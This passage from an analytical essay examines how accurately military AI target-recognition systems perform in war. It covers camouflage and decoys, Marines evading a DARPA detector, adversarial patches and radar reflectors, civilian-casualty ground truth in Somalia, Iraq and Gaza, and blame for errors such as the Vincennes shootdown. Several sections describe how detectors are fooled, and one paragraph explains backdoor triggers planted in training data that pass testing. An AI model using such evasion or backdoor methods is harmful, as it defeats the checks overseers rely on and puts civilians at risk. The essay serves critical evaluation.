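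Porter and colleagues propose a more gradual scheme, modelled on the training of hospital doctors. An armed force would first field only the system's least risky function, under supervision, and have the system record what it would have done with the riskier ones. For example, a drone approved only for surveillance could log which vehicles it would have attacked, and analysts could compare the log with what they later learned about those vehicles. This would produce test data from the war without anyone being shot because of the software's output, but it would take time, and someone would have to find out what the vehicles were.

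In wartime, forces tend to relax the limits on how they use a weapon. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles when they needed to. The crews could judge whether the new technique worked. But if they moved a target-recognition system from desert to city, its confidence scores might stay at 90% and give them no sign that it had stopped working.

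## How do camouflage, decoys and deliberate deception change the error rate?

An enemy who expects an attack looks for whatever recognition software misses and does more of it, whereas the weather doesn't change in response to the software's weaknesses. A trial's average error rate therefore can't predict how the software will perform against that enemy, however large the trial is.

Suppose that software finds 95% of undisguised vehicles and 20% of disguised ones. In the trial, 5% of the vehicles have a disguise, so the software finds 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 91% of them all. In the war, the enemy disguises 80% of its vehicles. The software now finds 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 20%, or 35%, although it recognises each kind as well as before. If d is the disguised share, then

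share found = 95% − 75% × d

Testers can measure everything in this formula except d, which the enemy chooses after the test. If they publish the two rates separately, a commander can see that the result could be anywhere from 95% down to 20%, which the 91% figure alone doesn't show.

Even 20% may be too high, because it is an average over the disguises the testers tried. Suppose the software found 40% of painted vehicles, 15% of those under netting and 5% of those behind cut branches. An enemy that discovered this would use only branches, and the software would find 23% of all its vehicles instead of 35%. But a launcher behind a pile of branches can't move off quickly, so an army that is fighting could rarely keep d near 100%.

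Decoys cause false reports instead of missed targets. If an army with 100 launchers sets out 300 dummies, and the software reports 90% of each as launchers, the operator receives 90 correct reports and 270 false ones. The software's recall is still high, at 90%, but if the operator struck every reported target, three strikes in four would hit a dummy.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

The best-known case comes from Squad X, a DARPA programme that developed technology to warn an infantry squad of people approaching. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system so that engineers could train it to detect people. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged the Marines to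 reach and touch the robot carrying the system without being detected. The robot stood in a traffic circle, according to Business Insider.

Eight Marines tried to approach the system undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box as they moved, and another approached behind a fir tree. The system had been trained to recognise people walking, so it missed people who moved differently or hid their shape.

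The Marines evaded the system after a week with it, without needing access to its code. But the story is an anecdote from Phil Root, a DARPA official, and some of the Marines moved in pairs, so there were fewer than eight separate tests. It would also help to know how many people the system detected that day when they walked normally. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result doesn't indicate what AI could do by 2023. A detector trained on more varied pictures might well recognise somebody doing a somersault. The box is a harder problem because, if it covers the people completely, a detector of human shapes has nothing to detect. A sentry would notice them only because a box crossing a road is unusual.

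### Patterns on screen and outdoors

An adversarial pattern is an image computed to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Researchers have printed such patterns and put them on or around vehicles to test whether detectors miss the vehicles. The patterns usually work well when researchers paste them into a digital picture, but less well when a camera photographs them.

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) shows that patterns reduced two detectors' confidence less when printed than when applied digitally. The detectors' average confidence was 0.96 and 0.98 on unaltered images, and it fell to 0.55 and 0.77 with digital patterns. With printed copies of the same patterns it was 0.88 and 0.93, and the detectors still found the objects.

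The gap between on-screen and outdoor results is less consistent for cars seen from the air. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that the patch arrangement that worked best on screen cut a detector's confidence by 86%, but by only 25% to 57% in an outdoor street. Another arrangement cut it by 73% on screen and by 66% to 80% in the street, but by anywhere from 25% to 79% in a car park. Woo and Lee credit their outdoor results to the 2021 study *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

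A detector can lose confidence in a car and still report it. If it normally scores the car at 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5, it would still report the car after the weakest outdoor result, which lowers the score to 0.67, but miss it after the strongest, which lowers the score to 0.18. Some of the effect comes from the presence of any pattern, since random patterns cut confidence by 16% to 29% on screen.

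These tests favoured the attacker. Woo and Lee assumed that the attacker knows everything about the detector, which was YOLOv3, an old design, and the cameras were only about 40 to 60 metres up. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put printed patterns in a desert scene and found them "entirely ineffective" against detectors trained on aerial and satellite images. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that computed camouflage on a 1:18 scale model of a vehicle fooled three families of detectors between 66% and 73% of the time. Those rates were lower than in simulation, and they may not apply to a real truck seen from a kilometre away.

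Distribution shift probably explains much of this spread. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) found that a pattern's effect depends heavily on its position in the scene, and that printed colours look different depending on the camera and surroundings. Patterns perfected on a computer, like detectors trained on one, may therefore work less well in the field.

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated metal reflectors placed on and near a target, which add bright echoes to its radar image. With four reflectors and full knowledge of the target-recognition network, they fooled it 69% of the time, even though the simulated attacker didn't know the radar's viewing angle. They also explain that radar is a tempting target because people find its images hard to read, which makes them rely more on software and less likely to notice anything odd. Nobody has yet tested such an attack on radar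 outdoors.

In photographs, people often would notice. In-Q-Tel's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, a post from an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, reports that the patterns are easy to detect and asks whether they count as camouflage at all. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for RAND, likewise conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply. They require too much knowledge of the target system, and ordinary concealment is often cheaper and works better. (Several people worked on both this report and the desert test.)

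That conclusion is reassuring about computed patterns, but not about the average error rate. If an enemy uses netting instead because it works better, the share of vehicles found still falls.

### Camouflage and decoys in Ukraine

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes Ihor Matviyuk of Aero Center, a Ukrainian drone maker, as saying that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the enemy camouflages them. This is plausible. In the invented example at the start, the software's success rate would fall below half once the enemy disguised more than 60% of its vehicles, and an army that has spent years under drone attack might well do that. But the remark comes without a count of targets or a success rate for human pilots looking for the same ones. It carries some weight because drone makers rarely gain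 by understating what software can do, although a company that sells drones with a pilot in charge has less to lose by doing so.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is more optimistic, stating that recognition software "counters decoys and camouflage, which can deceive the human eye", and that drones can now recognise targets about a kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres. Software could in principle detect decoys and camouflage that fool people, because a network can learn faint differences that a tired pilot overlooks. CSIS adds that the software needs continuous updates as the enemy refines its methods, so high accuracy against current decoys may not carry over to later ones.

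Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance software for drones, told the Kyiv Independent that the software can keep track of vehicles as they drive through shadows and of soldiers under trees. He also cited preliminary results from one brigade, whose drones went from hitting 20% of their targets to 80%. Both claims are consistent with Matviyuk's account, because tracking a vehicle over the last stretch of a flight is easier than finding it under a net, and the hit rate covers only targets that somebody had already found.

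In Zaporizhzhia, people are trying to protect civilians by fooling the software on Russian drones. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station there. Operators sent it towards the station and onboard software chose the final aim point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which relays a New York Times investigation. The drone hit an apartment building on the way. The Russians had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

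The drone's computer had no encryption, so Ukrainian investigators could read which kinds of object it was searching for. The city's defences now include plastic sheeting, propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Neither outlet reports whether the sheeting works, but the case shows that an opponent who obtains a copy of a system can quickly learn what it searches for.

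### How deception endangers civilians

International humanitarian law permits camouflage and decoys. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian, but some fighters do so anyway, and others wear ordinary clothes because they have no uniform. If this makes fighters harder to detect, attackers may become less selective.

The launcher software in the earlier example finds 90 of 100 launchers and wrongly reports 495 of 9,900 other vehicles. If the enemy disguises its launchers as delivery trucks, the software finds only 40. Operators lower the confidence threshold until it finds 80, but this raises the false positive rate from 5% to, say, 15%, so the software now wrongly reports 1,485 ordinary vehicles. The extra danger falls on people who drive real delivery trucks. Soldiers make the same kind of adjustment when they become suspicious of everyone after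 an ambush by men in civilian clothes.

An opponent might also want civilians to be hit, for instance to discredit the attacker. The published tests of patterns give little evidence of how easily someone could do this by making a machine mistake a bus for a launcher. Woo and Lee tried to make the detector miss the car rather than mistake it for something else, and the RAND report also covers attacks that hide objects. Decoys require no knowledge of the software. A dummy gun in a village street can draw a bomb whether a person or a machine mistakes it for a real gun.

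### What NATO's pilots hit in Kosovo

People fall for decoys too. The usual example is NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbian forces in Kosovo. Haun (2019) writes that in the final days of the air war, American military leaders claimed to have destroyed half of the 300 Serbian tanks there. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff later put the figure at around 120. Three months after the bombing ended, officials lowered it to 93, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported.

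Newsweek then obtained an Air Force report with far lower numbers, which Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report* summarises. Investigators had searched Kosovo for weeks by helicopter and on foot. They verified 14 destroyed tanks and found evidence for 58 of the 744 strikes NATO had listed as confirmed.

Serbian troops certainly used decoys. In The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo*, a Yugoslav military official describes troops firing their missiles and then replacing the batteries with mock-ups, which NATO came back to bomb. But the gap between 120 and 14 doesn't measure how often this worked. According to The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, General Wesley Clark, who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, argued that the Serbs had removed most of the evidence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) rejected Newsweek's story of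 a cover-up, and its *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) disputed Newsweek's count. Pilots may also have claimed real tanks that they had missed. The earlier claim of 120 was more than a quarter too high if the true count was 93, and more than eight times the true count if it was 14.

A letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the investigators as thinking it reasonable to assume that the attackers had mistaken many civilian vehicles for tanks or armoured personnel carriers. Those errors didn't require deception, but pilots who know that the enemy hides its tanks have a reason to suspect any vehicle they see.

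Better sensors would have helped those pilots, and combining several kinds would help both people and software. A wooden tank may look real in a photograph but show up cold on a thermal camera. Suppose a dummy fools a camera 60% of the time, a thermal sensor 50% and a radar 40%. If the three fail independently, it fools all of them only 12% of the time. The RAND report recommends combining sensors in this way against adversarial attacks.

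Requiring all three sensors to agree means missing more real tanks. If each sensor independently recognises a real tank 90% of the time, all three agree on only 73% of real tanks. An enemy that knows about the requirement can also concentrate on hiding from whichever sensor is easiest to beat. If a report from any one sensor is enough, a decoy has to fool only one. Designers can weigh the sensors more cleverly than either rule does, and the enemy still has to do more work than before, so there is a real gain, but it is smaller than one would expect from the 12% figure.

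### Is deceiving a machine different from deceiving a person?

Machines and people are often fooled by different tricks. A sentry would be very unlikely to ignore a box with people giggling inside it, and a brightly coloured pattern that may hide a car from a detector makes the car more noticeable to a person. This is a reason to have both check the same images, provided the person also checks those in which the software detects nothing.

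The bigger difference between people and software is how an opponent finds their weaknesses. An army that captures a drone can privately test thousands of dummies on its software, which Serbian troops had no way to do with a NATO pilot. Whatever weakness it finds will be present in every identical copy. Buying software from several suppliers may not prevent a shared weakness, since the camouflage on the scale model worked against detectors of different designs. People share weaknesses too (the same mock-ups could fool one NATO crew after another), but a briefing can correct them faster than retraining can correct software. *Hacking AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that developers often can't patch machine learning the way they patch ordinary software, which leaves "enduring holes".

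Updates partly offset this. Developers can retrain the software and send the new version to every drone, and a pattern computed against the old version may no longer work. The opponent then has to search for a new one. Using identical software on many drones therefore helps whichever side adapts faster, and a trial held before the war can't show which side that will be.

A trigger that someone has planted during training is even harder to test for. A person who can tamper with the training data may teach a network to behave normally except when a chosen mark appears in the image. Unless the testers happen to include that mark, the network will pass the trial with the same score as one trained on clean data. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls it "intractable to test against all possible triggers" and recommends making the tampering difficult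 and monitoring the system in use.

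## Can anyone know who was actually struck?

The dispute over Kosovo was about tanks, which leave wreckage. It is harder to establish afterwards whether a dead man was a fighter. To measure how often a machine or a soldier picks the wrong target in war, researchers need ground truth, an independent and reliable record of what each object or person was. Testers on a range have this record because they parked the vehicles themselves. Researchers studying a war have to depend on the attacker's own assessment, survivors' claims, official investigations, or outside groups that record casualties.

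There is little doubt about what was hit in some strikes, such as the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that Livingstone describes, but there is much more doubt about most strikes.

### How a strike gets its label

The first label comes from battle damage assessment. Analysts compare images from before and after the strike, often taken by the drone that carried it out. Under US doctrine, they first judge the physical damage, then whether the target still works, and then what its loss means for the enemy's wider system. All three judgments are about the intended target. A collapsed roof shows that the bomb hit the building, but not who was inside. If the analysts believed beforehand that the building was a headquarters, they will probably record a destroyed headquarters unless the images contradict that belief.

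For example, after a strike near Galkayo, Somalia, in July 2021, U.S. Africa Command (AFRICOM) said that its battle damage assessment was still pending, according to the copy of its statement kept by Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm. The command still gave an initial assessment that no civilians were harmed, because the strike targeted "known al-Shabaab fighters" in a remote area. That may well have been true. But in such statements the command assumes that it identified its targets correctly, so nobody can use them to check how often it does.

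Men are especially likely to be counted as fighters by default. *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (The Intercept, 2020) reports that Donald Bolduc, a retired general who headed US special operations in Africa, said men of military age counted as legitimate targets if they were seen with suspected al-Shabaab members in places the US considered supportive of the group. The Intercept (2019) had already found signs that AFRICOM might be classifying all such men as combatants after killing them. Local sources allege that two of the men who died with Luul Dahir Mohamed and her daughter in 2018 were also civilians, but AFRICOM has never accepted this.

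AFRICOM has a legal argument for part of its approach. Its *Civilian Harm Report* says the command's assessments exclude civilians who lost their protection by engaging in hostilities, and AFRICOM also treats members of armed groups as lawful targets. But it is hard to prove that a particular dead man belonged to either category, and often the only evidence is the intelligence that led to the strike.

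A wrong label usually stays in place unless somebody challenges it. In Al Jazeera's *'Killed us twice'*, Luul's brother Abubakar says he contacted AFRICOM twice through its website and never received a reply. Other relatives may have no internet access or may fear the armed group that controls their area, and some strikes kill everyone who would have complained.

allAfrica's *Somalia*, a copy of AFRICOM's first quarterly casualty report, gives figures for the 14 months to March 2020. The command carried out 91 air strikes in Somalia and Libya and heard of 27 incidents in which civilians might have been harmed. It had closed 20 of these cases and substantiated one. The other 19 are not 19 findings that civilians were unharmed, because, as AFRICOM's *U.S. Africa Command Civilian Casualty Assessment Report; 3rd Quarter, 2022* explains, "unsubstantiated" means there was too little information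 to confirm the report. If none of the 19 were real, about 1% of the strikes harmed civilians. If all of them were real, and each came from a different strike, the figure was 22%. Neither figure includes the seven open cases or any harm that nobody reported.

Investigators could narrow this range by visiting the sites and talking to witnesses, but they rarely do. The Intercept cites a study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute of 228 US military investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators inspected the site in 16% of cases and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5%. The same researchers found that AFRICOM interviewed no civilian witnesses for the 37 reports it evaluated between 2016 and 2019.

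AFRICOM replied that it could not reach places in al-Shabaab strongholds and had other ways to assess claims. A visit could indeed get the investigators or the witnesses killed, and drone video and intercepted calls can reveal things that a witness didn't see. But if the strike team misread the video before it fired, an investigator who relies on the same video may misread it the same way. Evidence on the ground also disappears quickly. An explosion can leave too little of a body to identify, and Muslim families usually bury their dead within a day.

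### Counting from outside

Casualty recorders try to document each death separately, with a name, date, place and cause where they can find them. Airwars collects local news, social media posts, photographs and military statements. It rates a claim of civilian harm as "fair" if it has at least two credible sources and the military probably or certainly acted nearby at the time. By early 2020 it estimated that American forces had killed between 71 and 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, but AFRICOM admitted to two. Airwars estimates at least 8,300 civilian deaths in the war against Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria, while the US-led coalition has accepted 1,417.

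Gaps this large make it very likely that official counts are too low, but they don't show that outside recorders are right about any particular strike. Several news sites may repeat one mistaken post. Armed groups also have a motive to invent victims. Al-Shabaab claimed a US strike in February 2024 had killed two Cuban doctors it was holding hostage. According to VOA's *Africa*, AFRICOM confirmed the strike but denied that it had harmed the doctors, and VOA could not confirm their deaths. AFRICOM also said it had conducted no operations at the times and places of two other reported attacks that year.

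Outside counts can also miss deaths, particularly where there are no journalists or phone coverage. AFRICOM points out that it has classified intelligence that outsiders can't see. States could help by explaining how they count casualties, and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has recommended that they report publicly on all casualties and their circumstances. According to Airwars, Britain's Ministry of Defence has refused to disclose how it records casualties from its war against ISIS.

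Sometimes everyone agrees that people died but not on whether they were civilians or combatants. In August 2017, Somali troops accompanied by American advisers raided farms near Bariire. Community leaders said the troops had killed nine civilians. AFRICOM concluded in *Aug. 25 civilian casualty allegation assessment results released* (2017) that the only casualties were "armed enemy combatants". Even a gun beside a body might not prove that the person was a combatant, since a farmer in a war zone may carry one for protection.

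A disagreement about definitions can change a count even more. In its latest annual report on civilian casualties, the Pentagon counted no civilian deaths from its attacks on boats it accuses of smuggling drugs (The Intercept, 2026). If drug smugglers are civilians under the law, as many legal scholars argue, that count is wrong even if the military correctly identified every boat as a smuggling boat.

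### Visiting every bombed site

Human rights investigators usually go where somebody has reported civilian deaths, so the share of harmful strikes they find doesn't apply to strikes in general. For example, AFP's *US admits first civilian casualties in Somalia airstrikes* (2019) reports that Amnesty International found 14 civilian deaths from five American strikes in Somalia. Applying that rate to all 110 strikes the US had carried out there would give 308 deaths, but the other 105 strikes may have been quite different.

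The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal avoided much of this problem in *The Uncounted* (2017), a survey for the New York Times Magazine. They chose three areas of northern Iraq that ISIS had recently lost and tried to find every air strike there, including those that had killed nobody. They visited nearly 150 sites, interviewed residents, photographed bomb fragments and examined satellite images. They attributed 103 of the strikes to the US-led coalition and found that about one in five of these had killed civilians. By the coalition's own figures, 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had done so, or one in 157, which means the rate Khan and Gopal found was 31 times as high.

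The sample of 103 strikes was fairly small, so a result of 20% is consistent with a true rate in those areas of about 12% to 28%. But even 12% would be nearly 20 times the coalition's rate. A more serious objection is that the official rate covers all of Iraq, including strikes in open country where few civilians lived. If strikes on towns like those in the survey are unusually dangerous to civilians, the coalition missed a smaller share of the harm than the factor of 31 suggests. Some residents may also have hidden a relative's membership of ISIS.

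In about half of the strikes that had killed civilians, Khan and Gopal could find no ISIS target nearby. That resembles CNA's finding that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties from American operations in Afghanistan. The two measures are not quite the same, because fighters present during a strike could have left without a trace.

Khan later obtained more than 1,300 of the military's confidential assessments of civilian casualty reports, which the New York Times published in 2021. One case was a July 2016 strike near Tokhar, in northern Syria, in which American special operations forces reported killing 85 fighters. According to Khan, they had hit houses where families were sheltering and killed more than 120 villagers. The military later conceded that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died among the fighters. An analyst who used the first report as ground truth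 would have recorded 85 correct identifications.

The military's files also seem to undercount misidentification, the kind of error that better target recognition is supposed to prevent. The military cited it in 4% of the cases. At the casualty sites that Khan and colleagues visited, it was a major factor in 17% of the incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured. An armed force that relied on its own files would therefore see much less need for better target recognition.

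### Jamaame

In November 2025 explosions killed women and children in Jamaame, a town in southern Somalia. AFRICOM's *U.S. Forces Conduct Strikes Targeting al-Shabaab* announces air strikes on 14 and 15 November, about 55 kilometres north-east of the port of Kismayo, but gives no casualty figures. The command had started releasing fewer such figures that spring, citing operational security, according to Capital FM's *AFRICOM still ‘very transparent’, Langley says amid casualty disclosure concerns* (2025).

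The Guardian (2026) interviewed residents and examined photographs, video and X-rays of children's shrapnel wounds. It concluded that American strikes on 15 November had killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. Witnesses counted at least 15 explosions and described two missiles hitting a Qur'an school. They said that al-Shabaab, which broadly controls the surrounding territory, was not present in the town.

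AFRICOM completed its own assessment in 2026. It said the evidence did not show that US forces more likely than not caused the harm, which is its standard for holding them responsible. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*, which relays Al Jazeera's reporting, the command didn't say whether it had interviewed survivors, relatives or hospital staff. It said it could reopen the case if new information emerged.

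Much of the uncertainty is about who fired. Somali troops were attacking al-Shabaab around Jamaame at the same time. Drop Site News (2025) spoke to four witnesses and blamed at least 11 civilian deaths on a combination of American air strikes and Somali ground forces. Airwars collected 35 sources, which together describe at least 21 deaths but disagree about whether aircraft or ground forces caused them. One man whose wife and baby daughter died said he had seen mortar fire as well as about six bombs falling from the sky. Somalia's state news agency said Somali aircraft had also bombed the area. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths from 16 to 18 November, but these may not be the same 12 people as in the Guardian's investigation, given the dates covered.

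The evidence that children died in Jamaame is strong. American missiles probably killed at least some of them, since AFRICOM confirms strikes in the area on that date and several residents describe drones overhead and missiles hitting houses. Somali forces may have killed some too. But according to Singh and Ali (2026), the Pentagon attributed every civilian death it counted for 2025 to three strikes in Yemen, so its total includes nobody from Jamaame.

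A more-likely-than-not standard can be reasonable for a single case and still produce a misleading total. Suppose that in each of ten incidents, the evidence gives a 40% chance that American strikes killed the victims. On average, American strikes would be responsible for four of the ten, but the official record would show none because no single case exceeds 50%.

Even if AFRICOM accepted responsibility for Jamaame, it would not yet be clear whether target identification had succeeded or failed, because the command has not said whom it was trying to hit. It may have mistaken civilians for fighters, hit the wrong houses, or known about the civilians and attacked a fighter near them. Better recognition would help mainly in the first case.

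### Who checked Lavender?

The accuracy figure for Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’*, a 2024 article in +972 Magazine by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000. According to the officers, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of the people it had marked and judged it correct about 90% of the time. The army then approved its wide use.

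Because the staff checked people whom Lavender had already marked, the 90% is closest to precision, the share of marked people who were in fact militants. It does not measure how many militants the system missed. The sample was large enough to limit random error. If it contained 400 people, chance would shift the result by only about 3 percentage points either way. If the 90% was right and applied to all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them had been marked by mistake.

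The main problem is that the staff apparently checked the sample of Lavender's output against what Israeli intelligence already believed. According to Abraham's sources, the staff worked for the army and checked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas. The sources describe no independent evidence, such as membership lists captured afterwards or interviews in Gaza.

Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, of whom 70 are fighters. Another 20 are not fighters, but their intelligence files list them as fighters, perhaps because they share a name with one or use a phone that once belonged to one. The last 10 are not fighters, and their files show this. Staff who check the files will confirm 90 of the 100, so Lavender scores 90% although only 70% of the people it marked are fighters. Since the software learned from the same kind of intelligence, it is likely to repeat errors in the files, and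 checking its results against those files won't reveal them. The score therefore measures how often Lavender agrees with Israeli intelligence, even when both are wrong.

Lavender's true precision could also be higher than 90% if it correctly identified some fighters who were missing from the files. We can't tell from the score whether the true figure is higher or lower, and a larger sample wouldn't help.

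Abraham's sources mentioned shared names and second-hand phones, the two kinds of mistake in my example of 20 people. They said the system also marked police officers and civil defence workers, partly because its developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely in the training data. If the checkers used the term just as loosely, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct result. Affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil government, does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

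The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked, and said analysts must examine each target independently. If so, the analysts may have caught many of Lavender's errors, making the error rate of the attacks lower than the software's. But Abraham's sources said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was male. The military's reply doesn't include another accuracy figure or the results of the sample, so outsiders can't resolve this disagreement.

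### Somalia before and after Maven

Another way to judge targeting software is to compare civilian harm before and after its arrival. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars in partnership with The Intercept, did this for Somalia, where American forces received Project Maven's software in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results:

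| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Before Maven, there were about 39 recorded civilian deaths for every 100 strikes. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a rise in the rate to about 52 per 100 strikes. The increase in the share of harmful strikes, from roughly 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, could easily be due to chance.

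The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". American forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The new rules were looser and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. Bolduc said AFRICOM then carried out strikes it would not have before. Such a change could lead to more strikes and more harm per strike even if nobody used software.

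Suppose the looser rules alone would have raised the share of harmful strikes to 30%, and Maven's better detection lowered it to 20%. The figures after 2017 would look the same if the rules alone would have left the share at 15% and Maven's mistakes raised it to 20%. A comparison with strikes made under the new rules but before Maven would help, but that period lasted only about nine months, and the analysis includes it in the "before" period.

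According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, much of the information on strikes before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. This makes the two periods harder to compare, because the recorders may have found a different share of the harm in each. It is also unclear how many of the 153 strikes involved Maven, since its first users in Somalia disconnected it and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes use AI.

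*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the version in The Intercept, acknowledges these other factors. Its title is accurate but could lead readers to blame the software, a conclusion the data can't justify. The data do support Shabibi's narrower claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

Shabibi also describes a case in which Maven apparently outperformed human observers. During the 2019 raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria, it detected a vehicle they had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Someone compiling a record of Maven's performance from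 official findings would count this as a success. If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and that detection led to the deaths of two civilians.

### When some errors are easier to find

Incomplete records would matter less for comparing people with machines if they missed the same share of errors for both. There is little reason to expect this. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes with each of two targeting methods, and each method harms civilians in 20% of them:

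| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes that harm civilians | 200 | 200 |
| Share of these that anyone discovers | 50% | 10% |
| Harmful strikes on record | 100 | 20 |
| Recorded rate of harm | 10% | 2% |

Method B appears five times as safe, but the two are equally harmful. In general,

recorded rate = true rate × share discovered

If Method B actually harmed civilians in 40% of its strikes, twice as often as A, its recorded rate would still be only 4%.

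The share of mistakes discovered could easily differ between people and machines. One force might watch a house for three days before a strike and stay long enough afterwards to see a funeral. Another might use software to find ten times as many targets and send its drones to the next one straight after each strike. The second force would discover a smaller share of its mistakes, especially if it had no more investigators than the first. The bias could also run the other way, because software can save the images and scores behind every recommendation, which may make its errors easier to find than those of an analyst who kept no notes.

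Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists. Say the military finds 40 harmful strikes, an outside group finds 60, and 24 appear on both lists. The outside group has found 24 of the military's 40, or 60%. If it found 60% of all harmful strikes, there were 100 in total. This works only if a strike on one list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second. But armed forces often open a case because journalists or outside groups have reported it. The lists then overlap too much, and the estimate comes out too low.

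### Targets that nobody strikes

Even perfect investigations of every strike would leave out decisions not to attack, like that of the helicopter crew who recognised two children digging in a road. Forces sometimes learn later whether such a decision was right, for example when they capture somebody they had spared or when a vehicle they had chosen not to attack fires a missile. Those cases are unlikely to be typical.

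When a person has to approve the software's proposals, investigating strikes can't show how accurate the software is on its own, because every strike is a case in which the two agreed. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets, an analyst approves 80, and the force strikes all 80. A flawless investigation of the strikes finds that 64 of the targets were real, so the software and the analyst together had a precision of 80%. The software's own precision depends on the 20 rejected targets, which were never struck or investigated. It was 64% if none of them were real, in which case the analyst made targeting more accurate, and 84% if all of them were, in which case the analyst made it less accurate.

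## When a strike goes wrong, can the error be assigned to the machine or to people?

To compare how often machines and people make mistakes in war, investigators also have to decide whose mistake each wrong strike was. That is easy when a person or a machine did the whole job, but usually software supplies some of the information and people act on it, and either can be right when the other is wrong. Two air defence cases and two involving Maven show that people who agree on every fact can still disagree about who made the error.

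### A climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's radar-based combat system, Aegis, recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But crewmen told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up, and some had identified it as an F-14 fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had probably led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. This was the "scenario fulfillment" that Arkin wants robots to avoid.

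The ship's equipment may have contributed to what so far looks like human error. The large screens didn't show altitude, so a crewman had to read it off a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Another operator had apparently left the equipment that requests identification codes pointed at the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground may have answered. Aegis had also given the airliner a new track number, and later analysts suggested that the old number may have passed to a different aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would then have received accurate data about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

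An investigator could reasonably blame the designers for some of this. But the commander of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, tracked the same airliner and concluded that it was no threat, so the information was usable, at least by a crew that wasn't in a gun battle.

### Friendly aircraft classed as missiles

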